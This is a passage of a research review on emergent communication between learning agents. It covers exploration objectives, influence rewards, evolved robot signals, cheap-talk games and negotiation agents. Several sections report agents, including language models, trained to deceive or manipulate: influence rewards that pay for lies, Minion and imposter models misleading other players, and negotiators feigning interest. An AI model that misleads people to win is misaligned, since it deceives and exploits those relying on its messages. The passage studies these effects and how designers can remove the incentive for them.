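A channel can also stay unused even when the sender knows something the receiver needs. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) attributes this partly to a joint exploration problem, in which each agent can discover the channel's value only if the other is already using it.

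The urn learners described earlier were certain to escape from babbling only because their two states were equally likely. Suppose instead that state 1 occurs nine times in ten, and that the sender sends B 60 per cent of the time in state 2 and 40 per cent of the time in state 1. On hearing B, the receiver should raise the probability of state 2 from one in ten to one in seven. Action 1 is still much better, so the receiver does best to ignore the message, and the sender gains nothing by making it clearer. The receiver should change its action only if B is more than nine times as likely in state 2 as in state 1.

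Designers often add a small reward for random behaviour so that agents keep exploring. When this reward applies to messages, it makes the problem worse by pushing the sender back towards random messages.

### Paying both sides to start

Eccles and colleagues added one training objective for the sender and one for the receiver, each meant to get that agent to start using messages before the other does. Both are losses, so lower values are better.

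The sender's objective uses entropy, written H, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. A good signaller is unpredictable overall, because it uses many different messages, but fairly predictable to anyone who knows what it has seen. The loss is

L(signalling) = −λ H(m) + (H(m | x) − T)²

where H(m) is the entropy of the sender's messages over all situations, H(m | x) is their entropy given its history x, λ is a weight and T is a target, usually about half the maximum entropy. It might seem better to make H(m | x) as small as possible, but this led to poor solutions. The researchers suspect that a sender with no randomness left cannot easily revise its code, since switching gradually from one symbol to another means using both for a while.

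The receiver's objective rewards any difference that the messages make to its behaviour:

L(listening) = −Σ |π(a | x) − π(a | x′)|

The first term is the probability that the receiver takes action a given its full history, and the second is an estimate of that probability with the messages removed. If a message raises the probability of one of two actions from 0.7 to 0.9, the other's falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the loss is −0.4.

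Neither formula includes a term for the task. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most behaviour scoring well on these objectives earns little reward, and that most ways of responding to messages are harmful. They only wanted the agents to start using the channel, so that the shared reward could then improve the code.

They tested this on two tasks. In the first, sender and receiver each see a handwritten digit, the sender picks one of 20 messages, and both earn 1 if the receiver names the sum of the digits. Without communication, the agents can earn only about 0.1. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but can't reach it. The other can reach it but has to search for it. At every step, each agent sends the other one of five symbols. A run counted as good if it earned more than 0.2 on the digit task or more than 13 in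 Treasure Hunt, where 13 was the best result in 50 runs without communication.

| Extra objectives | Good runs, digits | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward in all Treasure Hunt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.5 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.9 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.2 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.1 |

The digit task also let the researchers calculate how much each agent could gain by using the channel better. The receiver's possible gain rose first with the signalling objective, and the sender's rose first with the listening objective, as one would expect if each objective gives the other agent a reason to use the channel.

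The codes were often crude. In the typical Treasure Hunt run with both objectives, the finder reported only whether the rightmost tunnel held treasure, and its partner had to search the other three. Lin and colleagues later found that the benefit of these objectives varies by task. They raised the average reward from 0.17 to 0.73 in a game where two agents must open a red door before a blue one, but only from 0.10 to 0.14 in a game where agents identify each other's photographs. Training messages to reconstruct what the sender saw worked better in both games, with average rewards of 0.98 and 0.35.

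### Paying senders for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. An agent's reward becomes αe + βc, where e is the ordinary reward from the environment, c is its influence, and α and β are weights. For messages, influence is

c = Σ D[p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s)]

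The sum runs over all the other agents. The first set of probabilities describes a receiver's next action given its situation s and the message m it received. The second set is the average of these probabilities over the messages the sender might have sent. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the first set differs from the second.

In the first table, the receiver that heeds messages takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B, for an average of 0.7. The sender's influence reward is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12, for sending A and about 0.09 for sending B. The average reward is 0.10, the same as the table's causal influence, which measures how much the receiver listens.

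The researchers tested this reward on groups of five agents in two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't harvest while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking depletes the orchard. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects, so the agents' interests partly conflict.

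| Training | Group reward, Cleanup | Group reward, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalizes unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three forms of influence beat ordinary learning, but only one beat the earlier method in Cleanup. The researchers reported results from the best settings they found and left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer competitor inflates the group's total.

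In one Cleanup run without a message channel, an agent rewarded for influence stood still except when it was going after an apple, so others could learn from its movements about apples they couldn't see. When agents in Cleanup had a channel, the best setting trained their messages using only the reward for influence, with no weight on environmental reward.

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might influence others harmfully through its actions, such as by getting in their way. They argue that messages are safer because nothing forces a receiver to respond to them. Only environmental reward trained the part of each agent that chooses actions, so a receiver should respond to a message only if doing so helps it collect apples. On this view, a sender can gain influence only by providing useful information.

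Two findings support the argument. A sender's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps, which suggests that receivers listened selectively. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, agents that others influenced more also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because settings that help agents learn well in general could make them both more responsive and more successful, even if the messages contributed little.

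### What influence leaves out

The formula for influence contains the receiver's actions but not the state of the world, so a lie that the receiver believes counts as much as the truth. In the first section's example of a request for help, the sender is in need 40 per cent of the time, and the receiver helps whenever asked. If the sender is honest, a request earns an influence of log(1/0.4), or 0.92, and silence earns log(1/0.6), or 0.51. A false request also earns 0.92, so the influence reward gives a sender that needs no help a further reason to lie.

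On average, the honest sender earns 0.67. A sender that asks only when it does not need help earns the same. One that chooses between the two messages at random, with equal odds, earns slightly more, 0.69, because influence is greatest when both messages are equally common. A sender that always asks earns nothing, since its message never varies.

When Eccles and colleagues rewarded the sender for influence in the digit task, none of 50 runs learned to communicate, and in Treasure Hunt the reward brought no significant improvement. They point out that, for a fixed receiver, the most influential way of sending messages doesn't depend on what the sender sees. Rewarding influence worked in the apple games, but it doesn't by itself give a sender any reason to describe the world.

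Any such reason has to come from the receiver. If the receiver in the help game keeps learning, it will stop helping a sender that tosses a coin, because only 40 per cent of the requests are genuine and refusing earns it more reward. The sender's influence then falls to zero. But the receiver still gains by helping as long as more than half of the requests are genuine, so a sender can ask every time it is in need and almost two-thirds of the time when it is not. The receiver's ability to stop listening therefore ensures at most that messages are worth heeding on average.

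Even this weaker guarantee holds only if the receiver is still learning, can tell from its own reward when a message has misled it, and meets the same sender, or similar ones, often enough to benefit from what it learns. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents interacted repeatedly, so an unreliable sender would lose influence over time, and that this may not hold in one-shot encounters. A public record can partly replace personal experience. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a game about sustainability, found that deceptive messages were less effective when agents could take each other's past actions into account.

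A receiver that has finished training lacks this protection. To show that the collector in Treasure Hunt was listening, Eccles and colleagues replaced the finder's messages with a constant symbol that normally indicated one particular tunnel. In the typical run, the collector reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when it received the finder's own messages. The symbol no longer depended on where the treasure was, and the collector would have followed it to an empty tunnel just as readily.

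Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained language models against fixed opponents of this kind. In their version of One Night Werewolf, players discuss who the werewolf is and then vote. The trained model plays the Minion, who knows the werewolf's identity and wins if the werewolf escapes. Its reward depended on getting the other players to vote for an innocent player of its choice. All five models improved, with the werewolf team's win rate rising by 48 per cent for DeepSeek-7B but by about 4 per cent for Qwen3-4B. The other players could become suspicious during a game, but they could not learn from one game to the next that the Minion was misleading them. The study measured votes and did not check how many of the Minion's statements were false.

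The listening objective also removes the protection, by rewarding the receiver for responding to messages whether or not this helps it. That is harmless while all agents share one reward. Eccles and colleagues warn that when interests partly conflict, both of their objectives could make an agent easier to exploit. Researchers have also observed receivers exploiting what senders reveal. A designer could reduce the danger to receivers by withdrawing the listening objective once the channel is in use, so the receiver can again ignore bad messages.

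Another option is to reward only influence that moves receivers towards the truth. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a version of the game Among Us, where crewmates try to identify an imposter who is killing them. They rewarded the speaker of each message by how much it changed the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assigned to the real imposter. They also trained the crewmates to name the real imposter after each message, which rewards listening only when it leads to the right answer. With both additions, crewmates won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of this gain came from the training in listening.

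Even so, the crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the real imposter, because it persuaded the others and the reward depended only on whether their listeners reached the right conclusion. The method also requires a trainer who knows the answer, and it can also train agents to deceive. When Sarkar and colleagues trained the imposters with the same reward but changed its sign, the imposters learned to accuse innocent crewmates, and other crewmates sometimes believed them. Rewarding a sender for the accuracy of its own report, instead of for its effect on others, would remove the reward for invented evidence.

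## Foraging robots that evolved misleading lights

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, gave robots points only for finding food and avoiding poison, not for sending signals or responding to them. The robots' lights evolved to guide or mislead other robots, depending on whose points decided which robots had offspring.

### The arena and the robots

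Ten robots at a time drove around a square arena, three metres on each side, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, which was visible from everywhere in the arena. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc beneath one of them, which was grey under the food and black under the poison. In each one-minute trial, a robot gained one point for every twentieth of a second it spent on the food disc and lost one for every twentieth of a second on the poison disc.

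Each robot had a camera with a 360-degree view and a ring of blue lights. Blue light near the food could help the others avoid a trip to the poison. But the robots' interests conflicted because only eight fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. The lights were cheap talk, meaning that switching them on carried no direct penalty and could hurt the sender only through what the other robots did.

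A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs registered recent contact with food or poison and the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. They connected directly to three outputs, two that drove the robot's tracks and one that switched on the blue light whenever its value was above zero. The robots did not learn during their lives. A genome of 240 bits, eight for each of the 30 connections, fixed their behaviour.

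The researchers simulated a population of 100 colonies of ten robots, starting with random genomes. After ten trials, they picked 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents, recombined some of their genomes, and flipped each bit with a 1% probability to form the next generation. They repeated this for 500 generations in a physics simulation, and the evolved genomes later produced the same behaviour in real robots.

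The experiment had four conditions, with 20 populations in each. Under individual selection, the parents were the 200 robots with the highest scores. Under colony selection, they were all members of the 20 colonies with the highest average scores. Under both, the new colonies consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots.

### Where honest signals evolved

The table compares each condition with control colonies whose blue lights didn't work. The percentages come from Mitri's (2009) doctoral thesis on these experiments, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*.

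| Colony members | Selection | Where robots tended to signal | Effect of working lights on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Near the food (12 populations) or near the poison (8) | +14.1% |
| Clones | Individual | Near the food or near the poison | +16.7% |
| Unrelated | Colony | Near the food or near the poison | +7.1% |
| Unrelated | Individual | Away from the food | −4.7% |

In the first three conditions, robots generally approached blue light where it marked food and avoided it where it marked poison. Marking the food worked better. Among clones under colony selection, it led to an average score of 259.6, compared with 197.0 for marking the poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and its blue light remains visible when feeding robots block the red light.

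Yet no population in that condition switched from the worse code to the better one in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal would have misled the others, and one that changed only its response would have gone the wrong way, much like the simple learners that got stuck in partial codes. In the other two conditions with honest signals, robots with the poison code used it much less consistently. They lit up during 18 to 24 per cent of their time at the poison, compared with 82 per cent for clones under colony selection. Four of these populations switched to marking the food.

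In the control colonies without lights, colony selection produced the worst foragers of any condition when the robots were unrelated and the best when they were clones. An unrelated robot's own score makes up only a tenth of the average that decides whether it reproduces, so its companions' scores can outweigh its own. A reward shared among trained agents can similarly obscure how much each agent contributed.

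In the fourth condition, robots in all 20 populations tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of the populations they were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues called the signals deceptive because they seemed to draw competitors away from the food. But it was unclear why robots would have evolved to follow a light that misled them.

### How robots gave away the food by accident

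Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, investigated this with unrelated robots under individual selection. They first made every robot flash its light at random, so that it was on half the time regardless of the robot's location. Light soon indicated the food anyway, because robots that found the food stayed there, and a crowd of flashing robots is brighter than one. After generation 2, blue light was always more intense near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the robots were consistently attracted to it.

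A test for positive signalling would have found nothing here, because a robot's light didn't depend on what it saw or did. The information came from the robots' positions. A designer who wants to know what agents reveal to each other therefore has to examine their behaviour as well as their messages.

To measure this information, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue light in each and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so on. The measure is

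I = (log 4 − H) / log 4

where H is the entropy of these four shares. I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the four, and 1 if, for instance, it is always in the brightest. For scale, I is about 0.12 if the food lies in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and equally often in each of the others.

The researchers then let the use of the lights evolve. At first the robots still flashed at random, and the information in their lights (I) rose to 0.12 by generation 16 as more of them gathered at the food. But followers crowded the food, so robots that stayed dark there had an advantage. Information fell steeply until about generation 46, and from generation 52 robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. The attraction to blue light changed later, rising until generation 36, falling until about generation 200, and then remaining slightly positive.

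After 500 generations, the robots still differed widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent were lit for more than half their time there. Among receivers, 32.6 per cent moved away from blue light, while 36.1 per cent were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average robot.

### Why some information always remained

Mitri and colleagues attribute the information that remains in the lights to a feedback between senders and receivers. When blue light is a good guide to the food, robots evolve to follow it, and a robot that lights up while feeding gets less food. As feeding robots go dark, the light becomes a worse guide and the others respond to it less. A robot then loses little food by lighting up while feeding, so selection does little to remove the mutations that cause it. These mutations appeared steadily, since the genomes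 in this version had 264 bits and a mutation rate of one in 100, or between two and three altered bits per new genome on average.

The evidence for this account is suggestive. The pressure to stay dark near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. The researchers also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots then lit up during 8 per cent of their time near the food instead of 12 per cent, as the explanation predicts, yet the amount of information didn't fall. With fewer harmful mutations the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food, which made up for each robot lighting up less often.

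Mitri concluded that the robots had evolved to conceal the food, not to deceive each other as the 2007 paper held. Blue light still pointed weakly towards the food, so on average it did not mislead robots that followed it. But concealment alone can't explain why colonies did worse with working lights than without any. The thesis attributes the loss to the 2.3 per cent of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored close to zero. Even if these robots scored nothing, they would lower the average by only about 2.3 per cent, half of the loss. Lights that drew robots away from the food may account for the rest. The lights count as manipulative because colonies did worse overall, but the evidence that individual signals were deceptive is weaker.

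### Changing whose success counts

The 2007 experiment tested only clones and unrelated robots. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tried five levels of relatedness in groups of eight, always with individual selection. They defined relatedness as the probability that another member of the group is the sender's clone, so it averages 0.75 in a group of seven clones and one outsider.

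The lights were a more reliable guide to the food in populations with higher relatedness, with a correlation of 0.58 across populations. Performance also rose with relatedness, up to a relatedness of 0.75. Relatedness made no significant difference to performance in control populations that couldn't see blue light, so the benefit came from the signals. Unrelated robots that could see the light did worse than these controls, which is further evidence that their lights were harmful. The total amount of signalling did not change significantly with relatedness, so it would have been a poor measure of honesty. Deducting 0.04 points for every time step with the light on left the overall pattern similar, as one might expect when the penalty is small and the same for true and false signals.

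Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology explains the effect of relatedness. As Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, state it, a behaviour spreads if

rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the individual that helps, b is the benefit to those it helps, and r is their relatedness. Suppose that lighting up at the food costs a robot 2 points and brings the rest of its group 5 points in total. Helping then spreads if relatedness is above 0.4. Among unrelated robots, it can't spread under individual selection, however large the benefit. Colony selection favours it even then, because the colony as a whole gains 3 points.

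The same pattern appears in robots that do not signal. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots that could push small tokens for an individual reward or cooperate to push large ones, which rewarded the whole group. Unrelated robots specialized in the small tokens, while clones mainly pushed the large ones. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (2015) reports that signalling partly broke down in bacterial populations that evolved with lower relatedness.

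Relatedness and colony selection both work like goal specification. The robots could still use their lights freely, but misleading the others no longer helped a robot's genome spread. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) applies this idea to artificial agents by adding the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, weighted by how similar the two agents' artificial genes are. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does without genes and bases relatedness on the agents' tasks and goals.

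### How far selection resembles training

Selection and reinforcement learning both make behaviour that scored well more common. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that when mutations are very small, mutating a network's connections and keeping changes according to their effect on the loss is equivalent to gradient descent (the usual way of training neural networks) with some random noise. Some of the robots' mutations were large, since flipping the first of a connection's eight bits could shift its strength by half the possible range.

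Related methods now work on much larger networks. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes *evolution strategies*, which score many randomly altered copies of a model and shift the original towards the alterations that scored best. These methods can compete with reinforcement learning in training language models on tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning for language models mostly explores by trying different actions, whereas evolution strategies try different parameters. This difference helps explain why honest signals evolved among clones under individual selection, even though each robot scored points only for its own food. When a genome made robots light up at the food, the sender lost some points but its clones gained more, and selection counted the success of every copy of the genome.

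Ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily do the same with ten copies of one network. It credits each action with the reward the acting agent later receives. A copy that lit up at the food would lose food to the others, so training would make it less likely to light up again. The food the other copies gained would reinforce their own actions, such as approaching the light, but not the signal that had helped them. To get honest signals from such learners, a designer has to add the other agents' gains to the sender's reward.

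## Learners with partly opposed interests: target guessing and bargaining

The robots' interests conflicted because space around the food was limited, and the researchers could vary the effect of this conflict only through relatedness and selection. Noukhovitch and colleagues built a game in which a single number sets how much the agents' interests conflict, from full agreement to complete opposition.

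### Two targets on a circle

In each round, the sender's target is a random point on a circle, and the receiver's target lies b degrees further around it. The sender sends a message about its target. The receiver sees only the message and picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target, measured the shorter way around. The agents want the same point when b = 0 and opposite points when b = 180, where any reduction in one agent's loss increases the other's by the same amount.

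A receiver with no information has the same expected loss wherever it points, because its target could be anywhere. Its loss and the sender's both average 90 degrees in that case, so an agent has gained from the channel only if its average loss is below 90 degrees.

If the receiver picks a point on the shorter arc between the two targets, the losses add up to b. If it picks the midpoint, each agent loses b/2, which is less than 90 unless b is 180. So unless the agents' interests are completely opposed, some arrangement is better for both of them than silence.

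Selfish learners found such arrangements only when the conflict was moderate. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that information transfer fell as b rose and became negligible at around 120 degrees. They describe communication as proportional to cooperation. Earlier machine learning studies had found no communication between competing agents trained by standard methods, so this partial success was new.

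A short calculation shows why a large conflict is difficult. Suppose the receiver uses whatever it learns only for its own benefit. The receiver's loss is 0 if the sender reports its target exactly, and averages 45 if the sender reports only which half of the circle its target is in. The table gives the sender's average loss in each case.

| Angle between the targets (b) | Sender's loss after an exact report | Sender's loss after reporting only the half |
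|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 65 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 120 | 120 | 115 |
| 150 | 150 | 130 |

Below 90 degrees, the sender does better by informing even a completely selfish receiver than by staying silent, and better still by giving an exact report rather than a vague one. Above 90 degrees, either kind of report leaves the sender worse off than silence. In the experiments, information faded out somewhat above 90 degrees, so what still got through between 90 and 120 degrees may have helped receivers at the senders' expense.

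### Codes that keep moving

Even a moderate conflict leaves the code unstable. When b = 60 and the sender reports which half of the circle its target is in, the receiver points 60 degrees past the middle of that half. For some targets near the edge of a half, the sender then does better by sending the other message. If the sender moves its dividing line by 60 degrees to suit itself, the receiver moves its points by another 60, and the code rotates around the circle indefinitely.

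A larger vocabulary doesn't help. In Crawford and Sobel's game on a line, each interval of an equilibrium code is 4b longer than the one before (at b = 0.1, the two intervals measured 0.3 and 0.7). Intervals on a circle would have to follow the same rule, but they can't keep growing all the way round and return to their original length. So as long as the receiver answers each message with a single point, no informative code is an equilibrium at any b between 0 and 180. The communication in the circular game therefore probably came from learning that had not settled or had stopped partway.

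Two later studies used the game on a line, where the equilibria are known, and reached different conclusions about whether learners settle. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) used very simple learners for both roles, each keeping a running estimate of the reward for each choice. There were six possible states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. In 1,000 runs at each of 101 levels of conflict (b), most pairs converged to an equilibrium, and the sender's messages became less informative as b rose. When b was between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Above 0.3, where babbling is the only equilibrium, they babbled. Allowing nine messages instead of six made no real difference.

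In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have under babbling while the sender earned more, which is manipulation. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good replies to a message, and that the sender's preference may have determined which one it chose.

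Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, paired a similar learning sender with a receiver that always gives the best reply to the sender's current code. They proved that when b is larger than half the step between neighbouring states, such a sender never settles on any equilibrium, not even babbling. In simulations with 21 states and b at 0.1 or 0.2, the sender used the same message for many of the highest states and reported each lower state almost exactly. But a sender in a low state gains by using the message for a slightly higher state, so the meanings kept drifting. Eventually the sender stopped using the message for the lowest state, and the receiver began treating it as uninformative. The sender then began using it in middling states, and the cycle continued.

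Both agents nevertheless earned more than they would in the best equilibrium under Crawford and Sobel's theory. This contradicts Garrido-Merchán's claim that informative protocols outside equilibrium cannot survive training.

The two studies differ in ways that could account for their results. Condorelli and Furlan gradually stopped their agents from experimenting, which fixes the code the agents have at that point. Calvano and colleagues let theirs keep experimenting a little, and their receiver adjusted at once to every change in the code. Calvano and colleagues expect a slower receiver to obtain less information, because the sender would be adapting to responses that the receiver was about to change.

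The outcome also depends on how quickly experimentation declines during training. When Calvano and colleagues set b to zero, so that the agents' interests matched, and reduced experimentation very slowly, the sender nearly always learned to report every state exactly. When interests conflicted, the same slow schedule lowered the sender's reward. A designer therefore needs to know whether the agents' interests conflict to choose the best schedule.

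### Information taken at the sender's expense

Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained agents in the circular game to send continuous values instead of symbols. The receivers learned to infer the sender's target and used that knowledge against the sender's interest. The researchers count agents as communicating only if both gain, which in this game means that each agent's average loss must be below 90 degrees.

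Adding the two losses together can't replace this test. The table compares three outcomes at b = 120.

| Outcome | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver picks its own target | 0 | 120 | 120 | 14,400 |
| The receiver picks the halfway point | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |
| No communication (averages) | 90 | 90 | 180 | 21,600 |

In the first outcome, the sender would have done better by staying silent. Yet the total loss is the same as for the even split, and a third lower than without communication. Someone who chose the best of many training runs by total loss could easily pick one in which the receiver exploits the sender.

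Squaring each loss before adding makes one large loss count for more than two moderate ones. If the receiver's point lies d degrees from the halfway point, the losses are b/2 + d and b/2 − d, and their squares add up to

b²/2 + 2d²

The squared measure is smallest when d is zero, so it favours an equal split, as Noukhovitch and colleagues proved. At b = 120, the exploitative outcome has twice the score of the fair one, but exploitation still scores better than silence (14,400 against 21,600). The measure helps researchers choose between runs, but they still have to check each agent's loss against 90 degrees.

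Senders kept revealing their targets, possibly because a network's continuous output tends to change smoothly with its input, so a message can reveal the target unless training actively removes the connection. An appendix to the study gives this explanation some support. When senders could also learn how much random variation to put into their continuous messages, the outcomes became much fairer. Noise lets a sender be vague in a way that a selfish receiver can't undo.

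### Bargaining with proposals and symbols

The earlier negative result that Noukhovitch and colleagues wanted to re-examine came from a bargaining game. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each kind of item was worth between 0 and 10 points to each agent, and neither agent could see the other's values. The agents took turns proposing which items they would keep. Either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal, and if they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

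The number of turns varied at random between four and ten. With a fixed limit of ten, the agent that moved first could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer that the other agent had to accept or get nothing.

The agents had up to two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding because an accepted proposal became the actual division. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. When the first channel was closed, the agents still made proposals but couldn't see each other's, so an agent that accepted was agreeing to a division it hadn't seen, with only the symbols to guide it.

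One recorded negotiation between selfish agents that could see each other's proposals began with a pool of five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued each at 8, 7 and 1 points, respectively, and the second at 8, 3 and 2. The first agent opened by asking for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, although the pool had only one strawberry. Three proposals later, the second agent asked for four peppers and one cherry. This division gives the second agent 35 points and the first 37, a total of 72. The highest possible total is 77, which requires giving all the cherries to the first agent and the strawberry to the second.

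Cao and colleagues scored each pair of agents by dividing their combined points by the highest possible total. Each agent's reward was its own points in the selfish condition and the pair's combined points in the other. The table gives averages over 20 training runs.

| Reward | Proposals visible | Symbols only | Both channels | Neither channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own points | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
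| Sum of both agents' points | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Visible proposals helped the selfish agents, who each got a similar share, worth more than half of what the whole pool was worth to them. Symbols did not help them at all. Their messages mostly repeated one symbol, and one agent, at random, took everything.

A score of 0.75 overstates how good this result was, because the joint fraction has the same weakness as the summed loss in the circular game. If the first agent in the example took the whole pool, it would get 76 points and its partner none, yet the pair would score 76/77, or 0.99. The fraction measures whether items go to the agent that values them more, and is a poor measure of whether either agent got a fair deal.

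### What sharing the reward changed

Without any channel, the shared reward raised the score from 0.77 to 0.95, and adding symbols raised it by another 0.04. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change of goal. Even without messages, an agent that benefits from its partner's points has a reason to leave behind items that are worthless to itself.

The remaining improvement came from informative messages. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from the item pool and the symbols. An uninformed guess was right 20 per cent of the time.

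| Agents using symbols | Second agent's values guessed correctly | First agent's values guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 25% | 21% |
| Shared reward | 81% | 26% |

With a shared reward, the second agent described what it wanted, and the first could use this to work out a good division. The first agent sent almost nothing useful itself, although the game gave the two agents nearly identical roles. In the selfish condition, the network could predict the accepted proposal 94 per cent of the time, but it did just as well without the messages, because the agents asked for everything.

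Agents with a shared reward scored slightly lower with visible proposals than with no channel. When they always had the full ten turns, agents with visible proposals did better than those without a channel. Cao and colleagues believe the agents were slowly learning to use proposals as signals, much as bridge players use bids to describe their cards.

The experiment compared agents that gave no weight to their partner's points with agents that weighted their own and their partner's points equally. It therefore can't show how little weight on the partner's points would have been enough to make honest reports worthwhile. A shared reward also doesn't ensure a fair division. In the circular game, agents that shared the sum of their losses would have the same total loss at the receiver's target, the sender's target or any point between them.

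### Why the selfish agents' symbols stayed empty

Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, citing Crawford and Sobel's theorem. But the theorem rules out informative messages only once the conflict passes a certain size, and nobody had shown that the conflict in the bargaining game was that large. The agents could gain a lot by trading items they valued differently.

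They also suggested a more limited explanation. Each game was separate and the agents had no memory of earlier games, so an agent could not punish a partner whose symbols had misrepresented its hidden proposal. If the agents met repeatedly and remembered earlier games, an agent that sent a false message might lose future deals.

Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result for the symbol channel. They also found that the bargaining game favoured one agent, which hid its proposal. One would expect this from an agent that already gets the better deal, because revealing its intentions would only help its partner resist, and the partner can't make the channel useful alone.

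They then changed how the agents close a deal, which removed the advantage. The agents learned to communicate even though they were still selfish, which suggests that a shared reward isn't necessary. The researchers concluded that communication emerges when both agents benefit from it. Either a shared reward or more balanced rules can create that mutual benefit.

The result also suggests that the original rules gave one of the selfish agents no reason to start communicating. This is more likely than an explanation based purely on the difficulty of learning, such as the joint exploration problem that Eccles and colleagues described, in which neither agent starts using the channel before the other. That problem would have remained after the rules changed.

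The failed replication makes the exact figures for the symbol channel less reliable, including the small difference between 0.75 and 0.77. It doesn't undermine the broader finding that sharing the reward improves the division, because that improvement appears even when the agents have no channel. The new result shows that the selfish agents communicated to mutual benefit, but not that they did so honestly, since both sides can gain from messages even when many of them are false, as in the request for help.

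Changing the closing rule alters the environment so that agents no longer benefit from the unwanted behaviour, without giving them a new goal or penalising their messages. In this it resembles Mordatch and Abbeel's decision to give each agent private coordinates. Designers who find that messages between selfish agents carry no information could check whether one side has too much bargaining power before they rewrite the rewards. The visible proposals suggest that making messages binding could also help. They worked for selfish agents from the start because an agent that made an unrealistic or misleading offer was bound by it if its partner accepted.

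### Negotiators that feigned interest

Agents that begin with human language don't have to invent a code, since their partner already understands the words. They can also use those words to mislead. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) studied such agents in *Deal or No Deal?*, using the task on which Cao and colleagues based their game.

The researchers collected 5,808 written negotiations between people recruited online. Each pair divided five to seven books, hats and balls. All the items together were worth 10 points to each person, but the two people had different, private values for each item. After ten turns, the negotiators could walk away with no points. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games (2024)* later used the same task with language models and made it fully cooperative or fully competitive by changing only the rewards.

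Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the human negotiators. This gave fluent messages but made the network too willing to compromise. They then tried two ways of making it pursue points:

- In reinforcement learning, the network negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation model and adjusted its messages according to its own score. The copy stayed fixed because, when both networks learned, their language drifted away from English.
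- In planning, the network drafted ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the highest expected score.

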